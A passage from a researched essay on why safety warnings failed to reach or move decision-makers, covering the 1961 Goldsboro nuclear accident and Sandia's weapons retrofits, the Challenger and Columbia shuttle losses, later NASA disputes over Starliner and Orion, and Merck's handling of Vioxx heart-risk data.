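The petition probably would not have changed Truman's decision, because his advisers had already rejected a demonstration and the preparations were nearly complete. But if he had read it, he would have known that dozens of the people who had worked on the bomb objected to using it without warning. Officials later took an interest in the signers. *Szilard petition, July 17, 1945* describes government lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important".

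### Two hydrogen bombs in North Carolina

In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion, given proper controls, "approaches zero". On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that the break-up pulled out safety pins that a person would normally have to remove. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through its arming sequence as if the crew had dropped it on purpose, but it did not explode because one switch was set to "safe".

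The other bomb fell without a parachute, so its main battery never started. Its switch had also been on "safe", but the impact turned the indicator to "armed" and broke the contacts inside. A crash could therefore move the kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from exploding. Charles Burks was an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical and safety systems. He later counted thirty-odd incidents in which such a switch was operated by accident.

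*Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* reports that the Air Force said at the time there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. But Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said a few years later that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented one. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote a secret two-page memo about the accident. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes Jones's judgement that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety" for flights on airborne alert.

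McNamara's remark shows that news of the accident reached the top. But nobody knew in 1961 how many other bombs had the same weakness. Two more B-52 crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattered plutonium, and Sandia set up a department to study the danger.

Its head, William Stevens, soon found a flaw in the usual assurance that the probability of an accidental detonation was one in a million. The requirement did not specify what that probability applied to. If it applied to each bomb, and the country had about 10,000 of them, the chance that at least one would go off was about one in a hundred. In 1968 the Pentagon set a clearer limit of one in a million for each accident involving a weapon.

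Stan Spray, a colleague of Stevens, led a group that burned and crushed bomb parts to see what would happen. In a fire, a charred circuit board could begin to conduct electricity, and solder that was supposed to melt and break a circuit could flow back and reconnect it. No one could predict which would happen, so any figure for the probability was hard to defend.

Sandia's engineers designed the bombs to fail predictably in an accident. A "strong link" blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a signal that a fire or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the bomb needs in order to explode, and it is built to break in a fire before the strong link can give way. New bombs began to carry both in 1976, but thousands of older ones had neither.

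### Why did the engineers wait sixteen years?

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and wanted the older bombs fixed or withdrawn. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces what followed, recording dates and names in unusual detail. Stevens worked with Peurifoy and took his side, so his descriptions of their opponents warrant some caution.

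Peurifoy first persuaded his superior, Glenn Fowler, a vice president, and they then put the warning in writing. The Fowler letter of 15 November 1974 recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of aircraft-delivered weapon and replace four others by 1985. In the meantime, it recommended telling the Secretary of Defense about the risk and keeping these weapons on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

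| When | Who had the warning | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | Sandia's top managers | Rejected a programme to refit the bombs |
| April 1974 | General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission | Listened without supporting it |
| November 1974 | Graves again, now in writing, and Donald Cotter at the Pentagon | Asked for detailed studies |
| 1979 | The Defense Department | Accepted changes to some weapons in principle |
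| March 1988 | Joseph Salgado, Under Secretary of Energy | Agreed that the matter was serious and referred it to Troy Wade, an acting assistant secretary |
| Early 1989 | Wade, in a letter from Sandia's president | Did not answer |
| April 1989 | Senator John Glenn | Offered to raise it with James Watkins, the Secretary of Energy |
| 1989 | Watkins and Richard Cheney, the Secretary of Defense | Learned of the danger, and a new safety committee ordered a study |
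| June 1990 | Cheney | Took the missiles of most concern off alert bombers |

The resistance began inside Sandia, where managers argued that refitting old bombs would suggest the laboratory had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the bombs anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. Cotter, who had once worked at Sandia, was offended. "It's our stockpile," he said. "We think it's safe." When Graves and Cotter visited the laboratory to see the burned circuit boards, both reportedly became angry. Spray gave the same presentation for years, and about 5,000 people had seen it by 1990, but the engineers struggled to find someone who would act.

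Limited money constrained the safety retrofits. Plans reproduced in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* made several changes conditional on a review of cost and feasibility. Work on safety kits for the B28 bomb began in 1979, but funding problems delayed it by a year, so Sandia did not expect the first delivery until April 1983. Sandia was also short of staff because the armed forces were ordering new weapons. The plans left out the W69, the warhead on a short-range missile that B-52s carried, while the Air Force reviewed whether changes were feasible.

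The armed forces also argued that safety devices could make weapons slower or less likely to work. A locked steel container for one portable bomb would have added weight and reduced "its military utility". In the 1960s, a safety mechanism in a submarine warhead did fail, so badly that the Navy had almost no confidence the warhead would explode in a war. Engineers spent four years trying to repair it before the government replaced every one. A commander who believed that deterrence depended on those warheads could reasonably see an unreliable one as a danger too.

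That argument justifies testing a new device carefully, but not keeping the riskiest bombs on alert aircraft in peacetime. The Fowler letter had already allowed exceptions where readiness absolutely required them. Officials also took more comfort from the studies than the findings justified. According to the National Security Archive, reviewers in the mid-1970s could not predict when a weapon might detonate in certain accidents, or even show how unsafe it was. Senior officials reasoned that because no bomb had gone off by accident, they could "do more studies" and wait for better weapons. Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers were similarly reassured by lucky escapes.

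In 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. In 1988, an expert told a closed Senate hearing that if the wind had blown the other way, the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl.

A formal dissent had brought changes faster. In a 1970 safety review of the Polaris submarine missile, one member, Richard Shay, argued alone that a crew member could tamper with the launch circuits. He recorded this as a minority opinion and showed how easily someone could get through the protective metal. The case reached the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, who eventually made the Navy change its equipment and procedures at a cost of millions of dollars. Shay had a single fault to demonstrate and a report that the reviewers had to issue, while the Fowler letter asked for changes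 to many weapons and its recipients could respond with another study.

By 1988 fear of offending superiors was weakening the scientists' warnings. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, received a draft letter addressed to the Under Secretary of Energy. He softened it and sent it to Wade, one level lower, to protect relations with the office Sandia reported to. In March 1989 Peurifoy arranged for Sandia's lawyers to examine whether the laboratory had adequately reported its concerns to the government. They found that it had, which may have protected Sandia but did not make the bombs safer.

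By luck, Senator Glenn visited Sandia the following month while he was in New Mexico to campaign for another senator. He heard Peurifoy's briefing when he was about to meet Watkins. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had led a review of weapons safety in 1988, then took the case to Watkins. Peurifoy nearly missed Moe's briefing because his superiors at first refused to pay for the trip and wanted him at a staff meeting.

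Even then the warning met resistance at lower levels. The laboratory directors' annual assessment letters now go to the president, but in 1989 military officers on the staffs of the two departments opposed any mention of the W69 in that year's safety report to the president. In spring 1990 the laboratory directors told Congress they were concerned, and in May *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missile on alert. Within weeks, Cheney temporarily withdrew it. Stevens disagreed that the directors had caused the withdrawal. Peurifoy and Moe deserve much of the credit, and some belongs to people outside the weapons programme whom neither department could easily ignore.

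That June a House committee also appointed three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the issue. The Drell panel reported in December 1990, shortly after Cheney had made the ban permanent. It recommended modern safety features throughout the stockpile, including explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. The report gave the engineers' case independent authority but did not cause the decision on the W69. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* says that the panel's concerns were later mostly resolved, in large part through the retirement of weapons. Sandia's managers had predicted in 1974 that replacing weapons would solve the problem. It partly did, but for sixteen years the country relied on no serious fire breaking out near the older weapons.

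### Where the warnings stopped, and what secrecy did

The question about the atmosphere passed the first two steps, because Teller noticed a possible danger and Oppenheimer judged it serious. It only partly passed the third, because it reached Compton but apparently not the president. Szilard's petition failed at the third step when Groves held it back. The engineers' warning failed at the fifth step in 1974, when it reached officials with the authority to press for changes and they did not act. The warning did not reach Cheney, who could order the missiles off alert, until 1989. He gave the order about a year later.

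Before the first test, secrecy kept outsiders from checking the calculations about whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, though most of the experts who could have checked them were already on the project. Secrecy harmed Szilard's petition more directly, because he could not publish it and the rules that protected the bomb also gave Groves control over the petition's route to Truman.

Secrecy kept information about the risk of accidental detonation from the engineers themselves. Peurifoy said he was unaware of many accidents for years because he had no access to the reports. Jones's memo on Goldsboro became public only in 2013, so for half a century people outside the programme had little evidence with which to challenge the Air Force's reassurance. The National Security Archive (2022) obtained Stevens's history through a request it filed in 2014. Stevens had written a version for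 wider circulation, but the Department of Energy raised its classification.

Some of this material did need to stay secret, since a full account of how a bomb can arm itself by accident might help someone arm one deliberately. But the Drell panel explained the safety problem in 49 unclassified pages, so Congress and the public could have had a similar account years earlier.

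## Why did engineers' warnings not stop the Challenger and Columbia flights?

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003. Fourteen astronauts died in the two accidents. Engineers had tried to delay Challenger's launch the night before, and others had asked for pictures of Columbia's damaged wing while the crew was in orbit. Secrecy, which had kept accident reports from the weapons engineers, played almost no part in either case.

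### The joint that opened

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters assembled from large steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract.

In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load, although the design assumed it would close. This worried engineers at Marshall but not Thiokol. One of the engineers, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and drafted two memos, in 1978 and 1979, that his branch chief signed. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either.

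On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. Nobody had expected gas to touch the rings, yet no one mentioned the damage at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second ring was not a reliable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, but NASA continued the flights.

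In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, warning of a "catastrophe of the highest order." A different joint had just come back with its backup ring eroded. Boisjoly wrote that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. The memo, reproduced in Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009), did not mention cold weather. Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, but its members struggled to get support, and in October one manager began a memo with the word "HELP!"

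Marshall also placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the O-rings. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials who decided on Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida could fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative there, asked them to prepare a recommendation and insisted that it be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

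In a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until at least noon to launch. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager on the call, took this as a recommendation to delay. His superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into.

The main conference began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber hardens and takes longer to seal. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the joint had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot "black just like coal" had got past the primary ring. Someone replied that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger when asked. Lund nevertheless recommended against launching below 53°F, and Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, agreed.

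George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was in effect creating a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately.

The break lasted about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they realised that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. They argued that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far. They also argued that the second ring would seal if the primary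 ring failed, although Marshall had formally stopped counting on the second ring three years earlier.

Kilminster went back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The people at Marshall and in Florida had not heard the private discussion, so they did not know the engineers were still opposed. McDonald, who was in the room with Mulloy and Reinartz, went on arguing for a delay after the call and was told it was not his concern.

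Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not have met this standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held the next morning. A prediction that every seal would fail would therefore have been wrong.

### Why the launch authorities heard nothing

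NASA ran the shuttle programme in four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol were at Level IV and Marshall's project managers at Level III. The warning reached Level III but did not reach Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager in Houston, at Level II, or Jesse Moore, the head of space flight in Washington, at Level I.

Lovingood had advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz did not, and testified that the decision was his own. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about temperature and then settled it. Lucas was not in the chain that approved launches, and did not pass it on because "that is not the reporting channel".

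Mulloy told the Commission that no launch rule had been broken and no waiver was needed, so the matter was "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". General Donald Kutyna, another commissioner, objected that if an airline had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off, somebody would at least mention it to the pilot.

Another clue went unreported because of the same habit of reporting only breaches of a rule. Early on launch day, an inspection crew measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, whose lowest joint later developed the fatal leak. The crew did not report the reading because there was no limit for surface temperature.

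### The flights left off the chart

The two sides had argued over whether past flights showed any effect of temperature. They looked at the seven flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage. Temperatures on those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and damage plotted against temperature formed a rough U shape, so temperature did not seem to matter.

They had left out the sixteen flights without damage, on the grounds that these contained no information about damage. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley put them back in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints the two plots, and the difference is plain even without any statistics:

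| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. This figure is slightly unfair to Marshall, because the cutoff for the coldest flights was chosen after seeing the results. The managers had all of these data that night and could have plotted them by hand.

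Dalal and colleagues also estimated the chance that a joint would fail catastrophically. At 31°F, the temperature forecast for launch, it was at least 13 percent. Waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. The 13 percent figure should be treated with some caution because it relies on what Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call an "enormous extrapolation" from launches at 53°F and above to one at 31°F. But Thiokol had originally wanted to wait because it lacked experience at such temperatures.

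Boisjoly had no such figure to give the managers. A figure of 13 percent might not have persuaded them, since it also meant that the flight would probably survive, but they could have weighed it against a delay of a few hours.

### One in a hundred, or one in 100,000

The disagreement about the joint was part of a much larger one about how risky the shuttle was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

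The shuttle's full record was closer to the engineers' estimate of the risk than to the managers'. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 67, as TechSpot notes. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was about 39 percent if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

Feynman also attacked the claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three because the gas had burned only a third of the way to failure. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a load that should not crack it at all, nobody would say the bridge has a safety factor of three. The damage shows the designers have misunderstood something. Thiokol's managers had used much the same safety-factor argument to justify the launch.

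### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

One explanation is that managers understood the danger and accepted the risk because they were under pressure to fly. NASA had promised Congress and its customers many more launches a year than it had managed. The Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed its position "at the urging of Marshall" and against its engineers' views to accommodate a major customer.

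Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* summarises, argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, although Vaughan had started out studying the launch as a case of rule-breaking. After each flight, engineers analysed the damage, a formal review accepted it, and the accepted damage became the baseline for the next flight. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Vaughan's other main idea, "structural secrecy", is that dividing work among specialised units keeps information inside them, even if nobody is trying to hide it.

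The record supports Vaughan on the main point. Hardy would not have launched over Thiokol's objection, which would be odd if he were deliberately gambling. A gamble would also have made little sense, because Thiokol had first asked only to wait until the afternoon, and losing a shuttle would harm Marshall far more than that delay. Aldrich's testimony fits structural secrecy well. Marshall did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the anomaly-tracking system never reported it to Houston. Marshall and Washington had discussed the problem the previous summer without involving Aldrich's office, and the funding for new test joints also bypassed his office.

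Marshall's managers did not fully follow the rules. According to Aldrich, the programme clearly required critical problems to go to Level II and then to Level I. A colleague explicitly advised Reinartz to tell Aldrich, but he chose not to. The Commission saw a wider tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them up. Schedule pressure also helps to explain why the managers demanded so much more evidence to stop the launch than to go ahead.

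The House Committee on Science and Technology ran its own inquiry and thought the Commission had made too much of poor communication. It saw the underlying problem as years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, who knew about the joint and did not fix it. A telephone call to Aldrich would probably have saved the crew that morning, but the joint would still have needed repair, so the Committee's view has a lot of merit.

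### Columbia: three requests for a picture

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not see what damage it had done. NASA's requirements did not allow any debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had hit it repeatedly on earlier flights, and managers had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem.

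Military satellites or telescopes might have been able to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss, counted three separate requests for such images:

| Flight day | Who asked | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob Page, who led the group studying the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida |
| 6 | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston |
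| 6 | Rodney Rocha, joint head of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, an engineering manager in Houston |

Hale and Austin both contacted the military about getting images, and the military began to look into it. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked other managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. None said yes. Ham did not ask Rocha's team, and the request was cancelled on 22 January. Shack told Rocha that management would not ask for pictures.

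Rocha had written in an email, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" After the refusal, he drafted a much angrier message that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

The engineers had to show a mandatory need for the pictures, which they could not do without the pictures themselves. The Board recognised that, as before the Challenger launch, managers were asking engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal requirement was to prove that it was safe.

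Without images, engineers at Boeing estimated the damage with a program called Crater. In the title of one slide, they wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that Crater tended to overstate damage. In the last line, they gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The piece that hit Columbia was therefore 640 times as large as anything the program had been checked against. The Board wrote that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life. Ham's team received the analysis as an oral summary that conveyed even less of the doubt. March and Simon had described this loss in 1958.

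Ham had also remarked that nobody could do much about foam damage during a flight. That was probably wrong. NASA studied the question at the Board's request and found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult and risky but feasible if managers had learned of the hole early enough. In July 2003 investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

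### STS-119: a launch that waited

A case from 2009 went better. On a shuttle flight in November 2008, a fragment had broken off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas to the fuel tank. On another flight, such a fragment might puncture a pipe and cause a hydrogen leak. The next mission, STS-119, was due to launch on 12 February.

By then NASA had given its engineering and safety officials a line of authority independent of the programme. Bill Gerstenmaier, who headed space operations, let the readiness review on 20 February run for nearly fourteen hours. The engineers could not say how likely another valve was to break, or what a fragment would do if one broke. Boisjoly had been in roughly the same position in 1986, but this time the managers treated the uncertainty as a reason to wait. Over the next two weeks, laboratories fired fragments at pipes, and engineers worked out how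 to find tiny cracks in the valves with an electromagnetic probe. NASA approved the launch at a further review on 6 March, and the shuttle flew safely on 15 March.

The engineers had an easier case to make than Boisjoly did, since they could show a broken valve and everyone in the room remembered Columbia. We also can't know whether the delay saved anyone, because the original valves might have worked.

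### Starliner: an argument that dissenters won

The improvement did not last everywhere. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed test flight. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. They recovered four and docked. After a summer of argument, NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

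In February 2026, NASA released an investigation of Starliner's crewed flight and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its desire to have two companies that could carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed tests. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigators found that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the underlying heat problem, and so misjudged how severe it was.

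The investigators interviewed 66 people about how the decisions were made. Some said NASA had to show the Starliner capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One said opposing the programme's position felt like "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes a finding that staff saw leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme as "dismissive of dissenting views".

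These are recollections of a bitter dispute, and Isaacman was criticising decisions made under a predecessor. Boeing says it has since made significant cultural changes. But the cautious side won, and events supported it. A different thruster failed as the empty capsule came down, leaving it with no backup for control in one direction. The investigators wrote that a crew on board would have died if the last thruster controlling that direction had also failed.

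### Artemis II: a dissent heard and overruled

NASA's next big argument was about the heat shield on Orion, the capsule that takes astronauts around the Moon. When Orion returned from an uncrewed test in 2022, chunks of charred material had come off the shield in more than 100 places. The public learned the extent of the damage from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. They decided to keep the same type of shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, and to bring the capsule down more steeply so it would spend less time in the conditions that caused the cracking.

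Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, thought this was a serious mistake. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he argues that NASA's main analytical tool could estimate when a crack would start but not whether it would grow or a chunk would break away. He also says 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces came off during the first burst of heating, before the phase that NASA blamed, so a new path "would do little" to prevent the losses. In The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*, Dan Rasky, who retired from NASA in December 2025, compared the plan to driving on while pieces come off a tyre.

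Unlike Boisjoly's warning, Camarda's reached the head of NASA. On 8 January 2026 Isaacman invited Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to a meeting of more than three hours with the heat shield team. But according to Ars Technica's *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, Isaacman said at the start that he had accepted the decision to fly. Camarda says he was not allowed to present his case, and that the meeting was meant to display transparency. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reports that both visitors appeared to accept the decision afterwards, but Camarda plainly did not accept it.

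There are also two accounts of the outside review. Its chairman, Paul Hill, says in Ars Technica's *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* that two members at first opposed flying the shield, that NASA's testing and openness won them over, and that the team agreed on every sentence. Camarda says Hill told members early on that the report would contain no dissenting opinions. Both accounts could be true. A unanimous report is less informative if unanimity was a condition of publishing it, and a short minority opinion would have been more useful to Isaacman, as Richard Shay's was in the Polaris review.

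Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. The landing alone does little to show whether the critics were right, because they had not predicted a disaster. One of them, Ed Pope, told Scientific American before the flight that it would probably succeed, but he thought the remaining risk was too high. The 2022 capsule had also landed intact.

The state of the shield is better evidence. Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026) reports that material came off in about nine places, compared with more than 100 on the earlier flight. NASA's explanation implied a large drop and Camarda's did not, so NASA seems to have been right on that point. But the steeper path cut the distance Orion could travel after re-entry, from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left less room to avoid bad weather. From Artemis III onwards, NASA is switching to a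 material that lets the gas escape.

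## What did drug company leaders know about the dangers of their products?

A drug company can get better evidence of danger than NASA's engineers had about the O-rings, because it can give its drug to one group of patients and a different drug to another, then compare how many heart attacks each group has. Merck did this with Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller it began selling in May 1999. The head of its research laboratories saw the results in March 2000 and concluded that the heart problems were real, but Merck kept selling Vioxx until September 2004.

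### The VIGOR trial

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain. Blocking COX-1 can make the stomach bleed, but it also makes blood less likely to clot. Vioxx blocks COX-2 and has little effect on COX-1, so Merck expected it to be gentler on the stomach. But COX-2 also helps the body make a substance that prevents clots, and some scientists worried before the launch that Vioxx might cause heart attacks.

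*How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) describes a trial called VIGOR, in which Merck tested Vioxx's effect on the stomach. Of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, half took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the dose approved for the more common form of arthritis, and half took a standard dose of naproxen. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. The researchers excluded people who needed aspirin to protect their hearts.

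Compared with naproxen, Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach problems. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. That is about 7.4 heart attacks a year for every 1,000 patients on Vioxx, and 1.5 on naproxen.

The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck's researchers thought a placebo trial would be unethical, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006). They settled on the explanation that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does.

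If that explanation was right and Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about 80 percent of heart attacks. Aspirin prevents about 30 percent, according to a review of four trials that Berman cites. Chance could account for part of the gap, since there were only 24 heart attacks in the trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen. But Merck had no trial showing that naproxen protected the heart.

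### What Merck's scientists told each other

Merck's scientists had discussed the danger before VIGOR began. In February 1997 Briggs Morrison warned colleagues by email that if they kept patients off aspirin, "you will get more thrombotic events and kill the drug". Alise Reicin, later one of VIGOR's authors, suggested excluding patients with heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". There was also a good reason to exclude people on aspirin, because aspirin itself causes stomach bleeding and would have made the comparison less clear.

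On 9 March 2000 Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's laboratories, wrote that the heart problems "are clearly there" and were "mechanism based as we worried it was". That is, he thought they came from the same action that made the drug work. Four days later, Reicin sent Scolnick the only study she could find of whether a drug like naproxen protects the heart, but it was about a drug other than naproxen.

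In January 2001 Scolnick emailed Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, that nobody could prove naproxen explained the whole difference. "IT IS IMPOSSIBLE TO KNOW THIS WITH CERTAINTY," he wrote, adding that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would never allow the company to dismiss the risk entirely. That August, Morrison called the company's analysis "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data".

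In 2000, Merck considered a trial designed to measure Vioxx's heart risk, but saw no "compelling marketing need" for one and worried about what running it would imply. Meanwhile, it gave its sales staff a card to show doctors, which omitted the VIGOR trial and made Vioxx look 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs.

These messages became public through lawsuits against Merck, so the best-known ones are the most damaging. Even so, they show that the company's most senior scientist warned the chief executive, so a hotline for junior staff would have added little.

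### Three missing heart attacks

*The New England Journal of Medicine* published VIGOR in November 2000. The article gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx compared with naproxen, but it reversed the comparison for heart attacks. It reported that naproxen carried 0.2 times the risk of Vioxx, which sounds much less alarming than reporting that Vioxx carried five times the risk of naproxen.

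The article also left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), explained that they had known about these three since 2001 but had assumed the heart attacks happened too late to include. Then lawyers obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000 showing that at least two of the article's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before it went to the journal.

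Three cases may sound like a detail, but they mattered to the argument about naproxen:

| Heart attacks counted | Vioxx | Naproxen | Risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen (95% confidence interval) | Least that naproxen must prevent if Vioxx is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) | 28% |
| With the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) | 40% |

The last column uses the end of the confidence interval most favourable to Merck. A naproxen effect about as good as aspirin's, plus chance, could explain the difference on the published count, but on the full count naproxen would have had to be better than aspirin. None of the three omitted patients needed aspirin for their hearts, so leaving them out made the danger look more confined to people who did.

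The authors replied that the extra cases did not change their conclusions. Berman points out that the journal is also to blame. Its editors could have asked for the actual numbers before publishing, and the journal later sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck.

### The trial that ended Vioxx

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon and gave half of the patients a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 on placebo. The Vioxx patients took 25 milligrams a day, half the VIGOR dose, and the difference appeared only after 18 months. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo.

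The committee monitoring the trial recommended stopping it, and on 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide. About two million people were taking the drug, and its sales had reached $2.5 billion the year before.

### Did Merck's leaders knowingly put patients at risk?

Berman argues that Merck's scientists knew early on that the drug could kill, and that they promoted an explanation for which they had "neither evidence nor belief".

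An investigation commissioned by Merck's board after the Vioxx withdrawal, however, found that senior managers "acted with integrity" and that there was "no basis" for the claim that they knowingly endangered patients to protect profits. A committee of outside directors hired John Martin, a former federal judge, to lead the investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* reports that his team interviewed 115 people and spent more than 53,000 hours on the work. Martin accepted that the scientists had misread the VIGOR trial, and he criticised some of the sales tactics.

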